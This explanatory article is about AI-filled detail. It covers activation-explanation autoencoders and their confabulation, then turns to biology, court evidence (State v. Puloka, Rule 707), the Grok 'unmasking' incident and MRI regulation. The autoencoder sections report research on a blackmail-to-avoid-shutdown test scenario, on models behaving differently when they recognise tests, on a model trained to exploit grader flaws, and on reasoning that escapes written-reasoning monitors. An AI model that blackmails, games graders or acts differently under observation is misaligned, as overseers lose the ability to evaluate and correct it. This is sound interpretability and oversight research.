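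### What a good rebuild confirms

Rebuilding the activation resembles a data consistency check, with the reconstructor acting as the forward model. If changing a claim does not change the rebuilt activation, that claim is like content in the null space, and the score cannot show whether the claim is true.

The comparison has limits, because a scanner's forward model comes from physics, whereas the reconstructor learns alongside the verbalizer. If the verbalizer always wrote "mouse" for activations that represent a rabbit, the reconstructor could learn to turn "mouse" back into the rabbit activation perfectly. A false claim can go undetected either because it doesn't affect the reconstruction or because the reconstructor has learned to use it.

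Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs of both when they deleted individual claims about the input text and measured how much worse the rebuild became. On average, deleting a true claim did more damage than deleting a false one. But deleting a false claim related to the text did more damage than deleting an unrelated one, so some false claims seem to carry useful information. The results were too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true.

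The researchers also looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. These changes reduced the score only slightly, so most of the information lies in the text's meaning rather than its exact wording. This test would not reveal a habit of writing "mouse" for "rabbit", because the French word for mouse would work just as well.

### How many claims about the input are true?

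Some claims in an explanation are about the text the target has just read, and anyone can check them against that text. Others are about what the target is computing or believes, and there is no record to check them against. Researchers call false claims in these explanations confabulation, and almost all their measurements of it cover claims about the text.

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) examined four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. A separate language model split each explanation into claims and counted a claim as supported if the source text stated or implied it. The researchers also tested whether a language model that saw only the explanation could answer questions about the source text or pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates.

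| Target model | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Questions about the text answered correctly | Correct continuation chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 79.4% | 98.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 84.7% | 96.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 85.7% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 82.7% | 99.0% |

The explanations were informative even though the text did not support most of their claims. In an example from one of the researchers' own autoencoders, the source text gave Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation was correct that the passage was about someone's real name, but the names it suggested, "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell", were all wrong.

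The figures of 76% to 93% combine claims that contradict the text with claims that it neither supports nor refutes, much like the intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations in summaries. A few of the unsupported claims may be true, so the figures are not rates of proven falsehood. A language model judged the claims, and it left out predictions of later text and claims about hidden computation. The figures therefore don't measure how often an explanation is wrong about the target's beliefs.

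Lek and colleagues then trained their own autoencoders on three open models to see how the explanations changed. As the reconstruction score rose, so did an index of confabulation and poor writing. The correlations were 0.78 for Qwen, 0.90 for Apertus and 0.96 for Gemma. The index is

I = ½(R/R₀ + D/D₀),

where R is the share of claims that are unsupported or contradicted, D is the number of writing defects per explanation, and R₀ and D₀ are their values before reconstruction training. If R rose from 70% to 77% and D doubled, the index would rise from 1 to 1.55, mostly because of the writing.

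Any two quantities that rise steadily during training will be strongly correlated, so these figures don't show that better reconstruction causes confabulation. However, the measures of unsupported content did get worse, by up to 11 percentage points.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found instead that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as they trained autoencoders on Claude models. The two teams used different target models, different judges and different starting explanations, and nobody has established which of these differences explains the disagreement. Better reconstruction did not make the claims more accurate in either study.

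### Starting from false explanations

Lek and colleagues cite an experiment that tested how much the starting explanations matter. Working with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the researchers asked Claude to write starting explanations in which every statement was false, and then trained the autoencoder as usual. The autoencoder that began with these implausible claims recovered nearly as much of the variation in the activations as the ordinary version.

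By the end of reconstruction training, another language model rated only 0.7% of this version's claims as plausible, compared with 7.6% for the ordinary version. Training had made the ordinary version's claims less plausible too, down from 21% at the start. The two versions had such similar reconstruction scores that a user could hardly have told from them that the ordinary version's explanations were about ten times as likely to be right.

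Training did remove some kinds of false content. In another run, every starting explanation ended with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage. This sentence disappeared within the first 100 of about 800 training steps. It was the same for every activation, so it gave the reconstructor no information and took up space in an explanation of limited length. Reconstruction training discourages uninformative text, but it can keep false text that helps identify the activation.

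The autoencoder's score may depend mostly on a small part of each explanation. Explanations usually end with a passage about the last word the target has read, and Claude typically quoted that word correctly even when told to make everything else up. An autoencoder that started from these final passages alone scored 0.67, against 0.70 for the ordinary version, so the rest of the explanation may be only weakly constrained. This experiment used one small model and a fairly small set of texts, and the effect could be weaker in larger systems.

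### Rewarding more than the average

Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to the loss. One explanation may be compatible with many activations, but the reconstructor has to return a single estimate. If all activations have length 1, its best estimate points in the direction of their average, μ(z), and the lowest expected error is

2 - 2‖μ(z)‖.

Suppose an activation is an arrow that is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. An explanation that correctly describes it as horizontal rules out two of the four possibilities. But right and left average to zero, just as all four directions do, so the lowest expected error is 2 with or without the explanation, and the verbalizer gets no reward for this accurate statement.

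Flow-NLA, the alternative that Lek and colleagues propose, borrows its training task from diffusion models: it adds noise to the activation and trains the reconstructor to remove the noise with the help of the explanation. Suppose the true arrow points right, but noise has moved it about halfway towards up. Without the explanation, the reconstructor has to output a compromise between the two directions. If the explanation describes the arrow as horizontal, the reconstructor can output an arrow that points right.

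The reward adds up the reconstructor's errors over many noise levels:

R = -½ ∫ E‖ε - ε̂‖² dλ.

Here ε is the added noise, ε̂ is the reconstructor's estimate of it, and λ runs from mostly noise to mostly signal. With an ideal reconstructor, the word "horizontal" raises the average reward by about log 2, which is the information gained by halving the number of possibilities.

The table compares the two methods on the same target models.

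| Target model | Method | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Writing defects per explanation | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary | 83.7% | 1.63 | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 71.9% | 0.99 | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Ordinary | 77.8% | 1.38 | 84.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 60.8% | 0.89 | 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Ordinary | 81.3% | 1.50 | 77.5% |
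| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 72.8% | 0.75 | 78.4% |

Flow-NLA's explanations contained fewer unsupported claims on all three models and were about as useful for answering questions about the text. When the researchers used the explanations to predict whether the target model would answer a request, refuse it or ask for clarification, the predictions were better for Gemma but slightly worse for the other two models.

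Most of Flow-NLA's claims were still unsupported. Its main benefit was that confabulation stayed near or below its starting level during training, whereas it rose under the ordinary method. Lek and colleagues note that technical differences between the runs make it hard to attribute the whole improvement to the new reward. That reward still favours any text that helps predict the activation, whether or not it is true. The mathematics explains why Flow-NLA can reward information that the ordinary loss misses, but it does not guarantee fewer false claims.

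### Trusting the theme more than the detail

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that many individual claims in the explanations are false, and they recommend reading the explanations for their themes. As in a shortened MRI scan, the coarse content is more reliable than the fine detail. For their autoencoder on Claude Opus 4.6, about 64% of claims about a text's theme were right, compared with 28% of claims about named people or things and 24% of claims about specific details. Many of the false claims were close to the truth. For example, one explanation named a particular historical chronicle when the text was about Korean historical records but did not mention that chronicle.

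A claim is also more likely to be true if it appears in the explanations for several neighbouring tokens. The researchers checked this by comparing each explanation with those for the nine tokens before it. Repetition is only weak evidence, though, because the same verbalizer writes all the explanations. If it tends to add a particular false detail when explaining texts on some topic, that detail could recur at every token, just as a diffusion model can put the same false structure into every sample.

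Another way to test an explanation is to edit it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, which ended with "grab it". At the line break, before the model had written the second line, the explanation mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited the explanation, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They then used the reconstructor to turn the original and edited explanations into activations, and added a scaled copy of the difference to the model's activation.

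When the edit was strong enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines made little sense. Adding a signal for "mouse" might also encourage that word even if the model had not been planning a rhyme.

A second experiment partly answers this objection. The user asked for an odd number, but the instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model nearly always gave an even number. The researchers then edited the explanation, changing mentions of a reward to a penalty. Adding the resulting signal made odd numbers more common and worked better than adding a random signal, even though the edit did not specify a number to output. However, the setup was fragile, and the effect did not appear in the publicly available version of the model.

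Both experiments show that the reconstructor can turn words into activations that have roughly the expected effect. They are less direct evidence that the original explanation described the model correctly.

### Claims about what a model believes

The claims most valuable to safety researchers are often ones that nobody can check directly. A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in real use. In one simulated scenario, Claude Opus 4.6 could have blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, but did not. Its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but an explanation of its activations described "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

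Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state that there is no ground truth for such a belief. They could only test whether signs of it became more or less common when they should. To do this, they took explanations at 50 random points in each of the model's responses and counted the response if at least one explanation referred to a test. They made three comparisons:

- Tests against real use. More than 5% of responses showed signs of recognition on 10 of 16 tests, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in writing. In real coding sessions the rate was 4%, or two out of 50, and both sessions were about designing tests.
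- Adding or subtracting a signal for "being tested" in the model's activations. The signs became more common when the researchers added the signal and less common when they subtracted it.
- Rewriting test questions to look like real requests. The signs became less common or stayed at the same level on all 11 tests, although several of the differences were within the noise.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives rates of 16% for a test of destructive behaviour in coding, 26% for a well-known programming benchmark, and below 1% for ordinary conversations.

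These percentages depend heavily on the counting rule. If one explanation in 1,000 mentioned a test by mistake, about 5% of responses would count with 50 explanations per response, but only 0.1% with one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the rates to compare situations, not as the probability that the model believes it is in a test. The method can also miss clear cases. In the blackmail scenario, the explanations showed signs of recognition less often than the model's own writing did, apparently because the 50 points rarely fell on the relevant passage.

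The first and third comparisons have another possible explanation. The verbalizer is a language model, and it might infer from an activation representing a multiple-choice chemistry question that the text comes from an exam. It would then mention tests more often for test questions and less often for realistic rewrites, whether or not the target had recognised anything. The second comparison is less open to this objection, but it mainly shows that the verbalizer can detect a signal that researchers deliberately added. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that the verbalizer could infer more than the activation contains, but argue that it has less opportunity to do so than a model that sees the whole text.

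Stronger evidence comes from cases where an explanation led researchers to something they could check independently. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The explanations suggested that it was treating the user as a native speaker of that language, sometimes before any obvious clue had appeared in the question. The researchers then found training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

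Researchers can also create a ground truth by training a hidden motive into a model. In one experiment, an automated auditor had to work out why a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 behaved oddly, for example by putting chocolate in recipes. The model had learned to exploit supposed flaws in the system that graded its answers. Anthropic reports that auditors without access to the training data found this motive only 12 to 15% of the time with the autoencoder, and less than 3% of the time without it. Autoencoders trained on activations from a later layer did not reveal the motive.

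### How far developers rely on these explanations

Anthropic used the autoencoders in its pre-deployment audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, but it tries to confirm their explanations by other methods before fully trusting them. The verbalizer also writes hundreds of tokens for each activation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to explain every token of a text longer than about 10,000 tokens.

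Developers nevertheless have a growing reason to read activations. Newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so monitors that read only their written reasoning may miss more (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Lindsey writes that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations directly.

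## When may filled-in detail be used as evidence?

Anthropic's auditors mostly treat an explanation of an activation as a lead that they still have to confirm by other methods. Biologists must also decide how far to trust generative software when it proposes a protein or fills a gap in an experiment. *Keeping generative artificial intelligence reliable in omics biology* (Burger, 2026) advises them to plan for the worst case and use each tool so that an unnoticed hallucination cannot become a false discovery. The paper covers "omics" research, which measures thousands of genes, proteins or other molecules at once.

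### Ideas to test and data to rely on

Burger lists ten uses in three families, without ranking them from one to ten.

| Family | Uses | Likely result of an unnoticed hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting hypotheses | screening candidate molecules; tuning a live simulation of a process; asking "what if" about a patient | researchers waste time and money on a bad idea |
| Generating experimental data | data showing what chance alone produces; extra control samples; altering real data to protect privacy, suit a new setting or fill gaps | researchers overlook a real effect, if they use the tool with care |
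| Developing software | simulation; estimating statistics from generated data; enlarging training sets; storing a model instead of the data | the software has a flaw, which users should look for as in any new tool |

Using filled-in detail to choose what to test is fairly safe because an experiment follows. A biologist who screens proteins with AlphaFold may discard a good candidate, but a bad one that passes the screen still has to be tested in the laboratory.

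Generated data are more dangerous when they replace measurements. Burger told ScienceAlert that the usual problem is software distorting real data during processing, which an investigator will struggle to notice. Learned reconstruction of a hospital scan carries the same risk. Doctors treat the image as an observation, and there may be no later test to reveal a mistake.

Burger considers some generated data acceptable because errors in them make researchers more cautious. CEA's *Anticipating hallucinated scientific discoveries in biology* (2026), a summary from Burger's institute, gives the example of a study comparing patients with healthy people. Generating data on extra patients is highly risky, since a hallucination would misrepresent the disease. Generating data on extra healthy people is safer, because hallucinations should add variety to the control group and make a false discovery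 less likely. There are also usually more data on healthy people to train the software with.

Suppose measured differences between two groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 when a gene has no real effect. Researchers generate differences meant to follow this curve and announce a discovery when a real measurement exceeds 95% of the generated values. The table shows what happens if the generated values vary too much or too little.

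| Standard deviation of the generated data | Genes with no effect that pass | Genes with a true difference of 3 that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 5% | 91% |
| 1.5 | 0.7% | 70% |
| 0.7 | 12% | 97% |

In the second row, which is the case Burger has in mind, researchers miss more real effects but announce fewer false ones. The argument is weakest in the third row, where the generator produces too many typical cases and too little variety, and false discoveries more than double. Burger assumes that the generated data are not obviously biased, but researchers would need real control samples to check that.

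Storage is the most questionable use on the list. Burger reports a suggestion that laboratories could one day keep a trained model instead of large amounts of data, and regenerate the data when they need them. Regenerated data might be adequate for testing software. But if a laboratory deleted its only recordings, nobody could later check whether a detail in the regenerated data had been measured.

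Rathkopf (2025), in *Hallucination, reliability, and the role of generative AI in science*, is more optimistic about using generative models in scientific inference. He argues that scientists can bound the risk of hallucination by building theory into the training and using confidence scores to screen out errors. This works best where the theory is mature and the scores have been reliable on similar cases. AlphaFold 3 gives low confidence scores to many invented helices, although AlphaFold 2 gave high scores to some implausible structures. For content in the null space, bounding the risk also depends on ground truth from another source.

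### Enhanced video in a murder trial

A court has to decide whether to accept an output as evidence of an event that nobody can repeat. The defendant in *State v. Puloka* was accused of shooting five people, three fatally, outside a Seattle-area bar in 2021. A bystander had filmed about ten seconds on an iPhone. The defendant claimed self-defence, and his lawyers wanted to show the jury a version of the video sharpened with Topaz Video AI, a commercial program. Judge Leroy McCullough excluded it on March 29, 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge's AI Video Rejection Evokes Broader Tech Evidence Issues*.

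The defence's expert was a filmmaker with no forensic training. He did not know what videos the software had learned from or whether it used generative AI, according to Resch's *When AI Invents the Pixels*. The prosecution's expert, a forensic video analyst, testified that each enhanced frame had about 16 times as many pixels as the original. He also testified that the software had removed information and changed the shapes and colours of objects, according to CaseBriefsCo's *State v. Puloka*.

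Any method that enlarges a frame 16-fold has to supply 15 of every 16 pixels, so the number of added pixels cannot have been the whole problem. Forensic analysts have long accepted bicubic interpolation, which calculates new pixels from nearby recorded ones with a published formula. Another analyst can repeat the calculation, and it uses no data from other videos. The changed shapes and colours are more serious because, if the expert was right about them, the enhanced video conflicted with the recording as well as adding to it.

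McCullough applied Washington's *Frye* test, which requires a new technique to be generally accepted by the relevant scientific community. He held that this community was forensic video analysts, not people who make commercial videos, and that the analysts had neither reviewed the software nor accepted it. He also found that the method was not reliable enough for expert evidence, and that the risk of confusing the jury and starting a "trial within a trial" about how the model worked outweighed any small value the video had. The jury saw the original recording and convicted the defendant in May 2024.

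The ruling does not bind other courts, and it rested partly on how little the defence could explain. A better-prepared party could disclose the training data, test the software on similar footage and fix its random starting point so that others could reproduce the result. But reproducibility would not make the added detail true. A program that always returns (9, 1, 5, 5) for the averages (5, 5) is reproducible even when the original values were different.

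Resch uses Cohen and colleagues' theorem on realism and uncertainty to argue against enhancement. The theorem does not give the number of false details, so a court cannot use it to determine whether an object in someone's hand is a phone or a gun. Tests on footage with blur, lighting and resolution similar to the evidence would be more useful, as long as they counted mistakes about small objects separately.

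### The stalled federal rule

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires expert evidence in US federal courts to rest on sufficient data and reliable methods. A party might avoid this requirement by submitting a program's output without an expert. Proposed Rule 707 would apply the same standards to output submitted this way. It would not have changed the *Puloka* case, which was in a state court and involved an expert witness.

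The judiciary's advisory committee on evidence voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal, with the Justice Department opposed. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* summarises the objections. The department thought Rule 702 already covered such evidence. A group of trial lawyers feared the new rule would also apply to location data and ordinary surveillance footage, and others worried that poorer parties could not afford the necessary experts.

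In May 2026 the committee revised the proposal but did not send it forward. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) sets out the new draft, which covers "artificial intelligence" instead of all "machine-generated" evidence and requires notice to the other side. The draft also normally requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the output, with exceptions when other proof is strong enough.

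The draft's explanatory note lists questions for judges, several of which bear directly on hallucination:

- Do the training data represent the kind of people involved in the case?
- Has anyone validated the system in similar circumstances?
- What records does the system keep or delete, and can others reproduce or audit its output?
- Have independent evaluators had access to it?

If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, a judge should usually find that the party offering the result has not shown it to be reliable. The party could still succeed by having an expert describe the training and present validation studies with a low error rate. But as with conformal margins, errors can be frequent in one kind of case even when the average is low, so it matters most whether the studies tested circumstances similar to those in the case.

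The proposal has since stalled. At a committee hearing in Boston on October 15, 2026, experts struggled to separate "AI-generated" conclusions from ordinary uses of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). This distinction is difficult for images because many phones apply learned processing before anyone sees the picture. On November 3, Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project. Federal judges therefore still rely on the existing rules.

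The committee is also holding a draft on deepfakes in reserve. Under that draft, a party who claimed that generative AI had fabricated all or part of an item would first have to offer evidence of the fabrication. The other side would then have to show that the item was more likely than not authentic. Both drafts could fail to cover an enhanced recording, because the event is real and only some of the detail is invented.

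### Why software cannot unmask a face

On January 7, 2026, a masked federal immigration agent shot and killed a woman in Minneapolis. Users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to "unmask" the agent, and a realistic picture of a bare face began to circulate, NPR (2026) reported. The footage never showed the agent without a mask, according to a fact check in Free Speech Center's *Minneapolis shooting prompts spread of misrepresented and fabricated images online*. The Minnesota Star Tribune later confirmed in *AI image of Alex Pretti’s killing is the latest altered photo* that the agent's real face did not match the picture.

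A mask blocks the light from the mouth, chin and most of the nose, so many different faces would produce the same photograph. The hidden part of the face is in the null space, and the software has to fill it in from its prior. The eyes, the forehead and the outline of the mask narrow the possibilities a little, just as swelling made the invisible lesion more likely, but only through patterns learned from other people's faces.

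For example, suppose the visible features fit one adult in 1,000. In a region with 3 million adults, that leaves 3,000 people. Even if the software could draw one of those 3,000 faces at random, it would have only a one in 3,000 chance of drawing the right one. Suppose also that one adult in 100,000 looks enough like the generated face that strangers would think it was them. About 2,600 adults in the United States would then match it, so an online search could easily find an innocent person.

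A search of this kind led to a false accusation. CP24's *AI-enhanced images fuel confusion, false accusations after Minneapolis shootings* (2026) describes how the picture contributed to users identifying and targeting a man who had nothing to do with the shooting. Burger's first family of uses is safe because a laboratory loses little by testing a wrong hypothesis. Publishing the hypothesis that a particular person killed someone can cause serious harm before anyone has tested it. The same caution applies in medicine if the test for a suspected lesion is an operation.

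Blurred faces are a less extreme case than masked ones, because the recorded pixels rule out some possibilities. But Hany Farid, a digital forensics researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told the fact-checkers that AI enhancement of faces was not consistently reliable even under much better conditions than a masked face provides. A blurred image might rule out a suspect whose features clearly conflict with it, but investigators should compare the suspect with the original pixels.

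Enhancement can also damage the parts of a picture that the camera recorded. After a second fatal shooting in Minneapolis, people shared an AI-sharpened frame from a genuine video. Full Fact's *AI-enhanced image of Minneapolis shooting shared online* points out that a kneeling officer had no visible hands, and that another officer's hand was where the kneeling officer's head should have been. These mistakes were easy to spot, but a realistic hand holding the wrong object would have been much harder to notice.

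### What device regulators ask for

Makers of learned reconstruction software usually need a regulator's clearance before selling it to hospitals. In the United States, most apply through the Food and Drug Administration's 510(k) process. They must show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, which broadly means that it is as safe and effective for the same use. In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation requires diagnostic devices to be accurate, precise and stable enough for their intended purpose. For most software used in diagnosis, an independent organisation called a notified body checks the maker's evidence.

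Neither of these general standards explicitly mentions invented or missing detail. Reviewers can ask for such tests, but a maker could satisfy the general wording with laboratory measurements and image-quality ratings that provide little information about rare false details. Comparison with an existing product is also weaker evidence if both products use learned reconstruction, because both may make the same mistake.

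FDA scientists developed the sFRC test, but it is a research result, not a requirement for manufacturers. A useful rule would require manufacturers to test their software against complete scans and report false and missing lesions separately for each acceleration factor. The scans would need to include small and unusual lesions, since a system that always draws healthy tissue would do well on healthy volunteers.

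### Records, comparisons and second measurements

Courts, laboratories and hospitals could all adopt some of the same precautions, the simplest of which is to keep the original measurements. In *Amicus Curiae Brief*, submitted to New Jersey's Supreme Court, the forensic video analyst Rosander (2024) argues that any changes to a video should be documented, repeatable and nondestructive. Resch advises defence lawyers to ask for the original file, the software version, the settings and any logs. For an MRI scan, the equivalent would be the raw frequency data and a record of the reconstruction software, because the finished image alone is not enough to repeat the reconstruction with a different method.

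Resch also recommends asking whether anyone made several versions and, if so, why they chose the one presented. If a program puts a gun in the picture in 10% of its runs, someone who runs it 20 times has an 88% chance of getting at least one picture with a gun. A jury that saw only that picture would not know how unusual it was.

Another precaution is to show a conventional reconstruction beside the learned one. For the true signal (6, 4, 1, 9) and the recorded averages (5, 5), the conventional answer is flat, (5, 5, 5, 5), and the learned answer is (9, 1, 5, 5). Comparing them shows that the learned method added the drop in the first pair. It does not show that the drop is false, and it does not reveal the error in the second pair, where both methods give (5, 5) instead of (1, 9). A doctor who sees a noisy conventional image beside a cleaner learned one may also trust the learned one more.

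Software could instead mark what the data do not determine. This works well for a masked face or a dead region of a detector, where the missing content has a clear outline. In a shortened MRI scan, the missing waves span the whole image, so strict marking would cover nearly everything. The pasting procedure of Iagaru and colleagues would be more useful there, because one can use it to answer a specific question about a particular lesion.

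Only another measurement adds information about the object itself. For example, measuring the average of the two middle values ruled out the answer (9, 1, 5, 5). Investigators cannot film a shooting again, but they may find a recording from a second camera.

Rescanning only patients whose first image looks suspicious can miss most real lesions. Suppose 10 of 100 patients have a lesion that the first scan cannot detect, and an ideal sampler draws a lesion in 10 of the 100 images. On average, one of those ten lesions is real. If a standard scan takes 14 minutes and can detect the lesion, rescanning those ten patients takes 140 minutes and exposes the nine false lesions. But the other nine patients with real lesions had normal-looking images, so they are not rescanned. Finding them would take 1,400 minutes, because all 100 patients would need a standard scan.

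Slower scans have other drawbacks. Other patients have to wait longer for the machine, and in the stroke study the faster protocol was also better at finding fresh damage. A rule that banned all filled-in detail could therefore cause more missed disease than it prevented.

A rule against using filled-in detail as evidence would be hard to apply consistently, because conventional methods have priors too. A smoothing filter, for example, can erase a small lesion. But users can usually state a conventional method's assumption and predict the kind of error it causes. This is harder with a learned prior, even one that is more accurate on average.

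The amount of checking should therefore depend on the decision as well as the software. A radiologist can reasonably rely on a learned reconstruction for a large abnormality that clearly affects the measurements. If surgery depends on a faint spot that could be in the null space, the patient should normally have another scan or a different test first, unless waiting would be more dangerous than operating.
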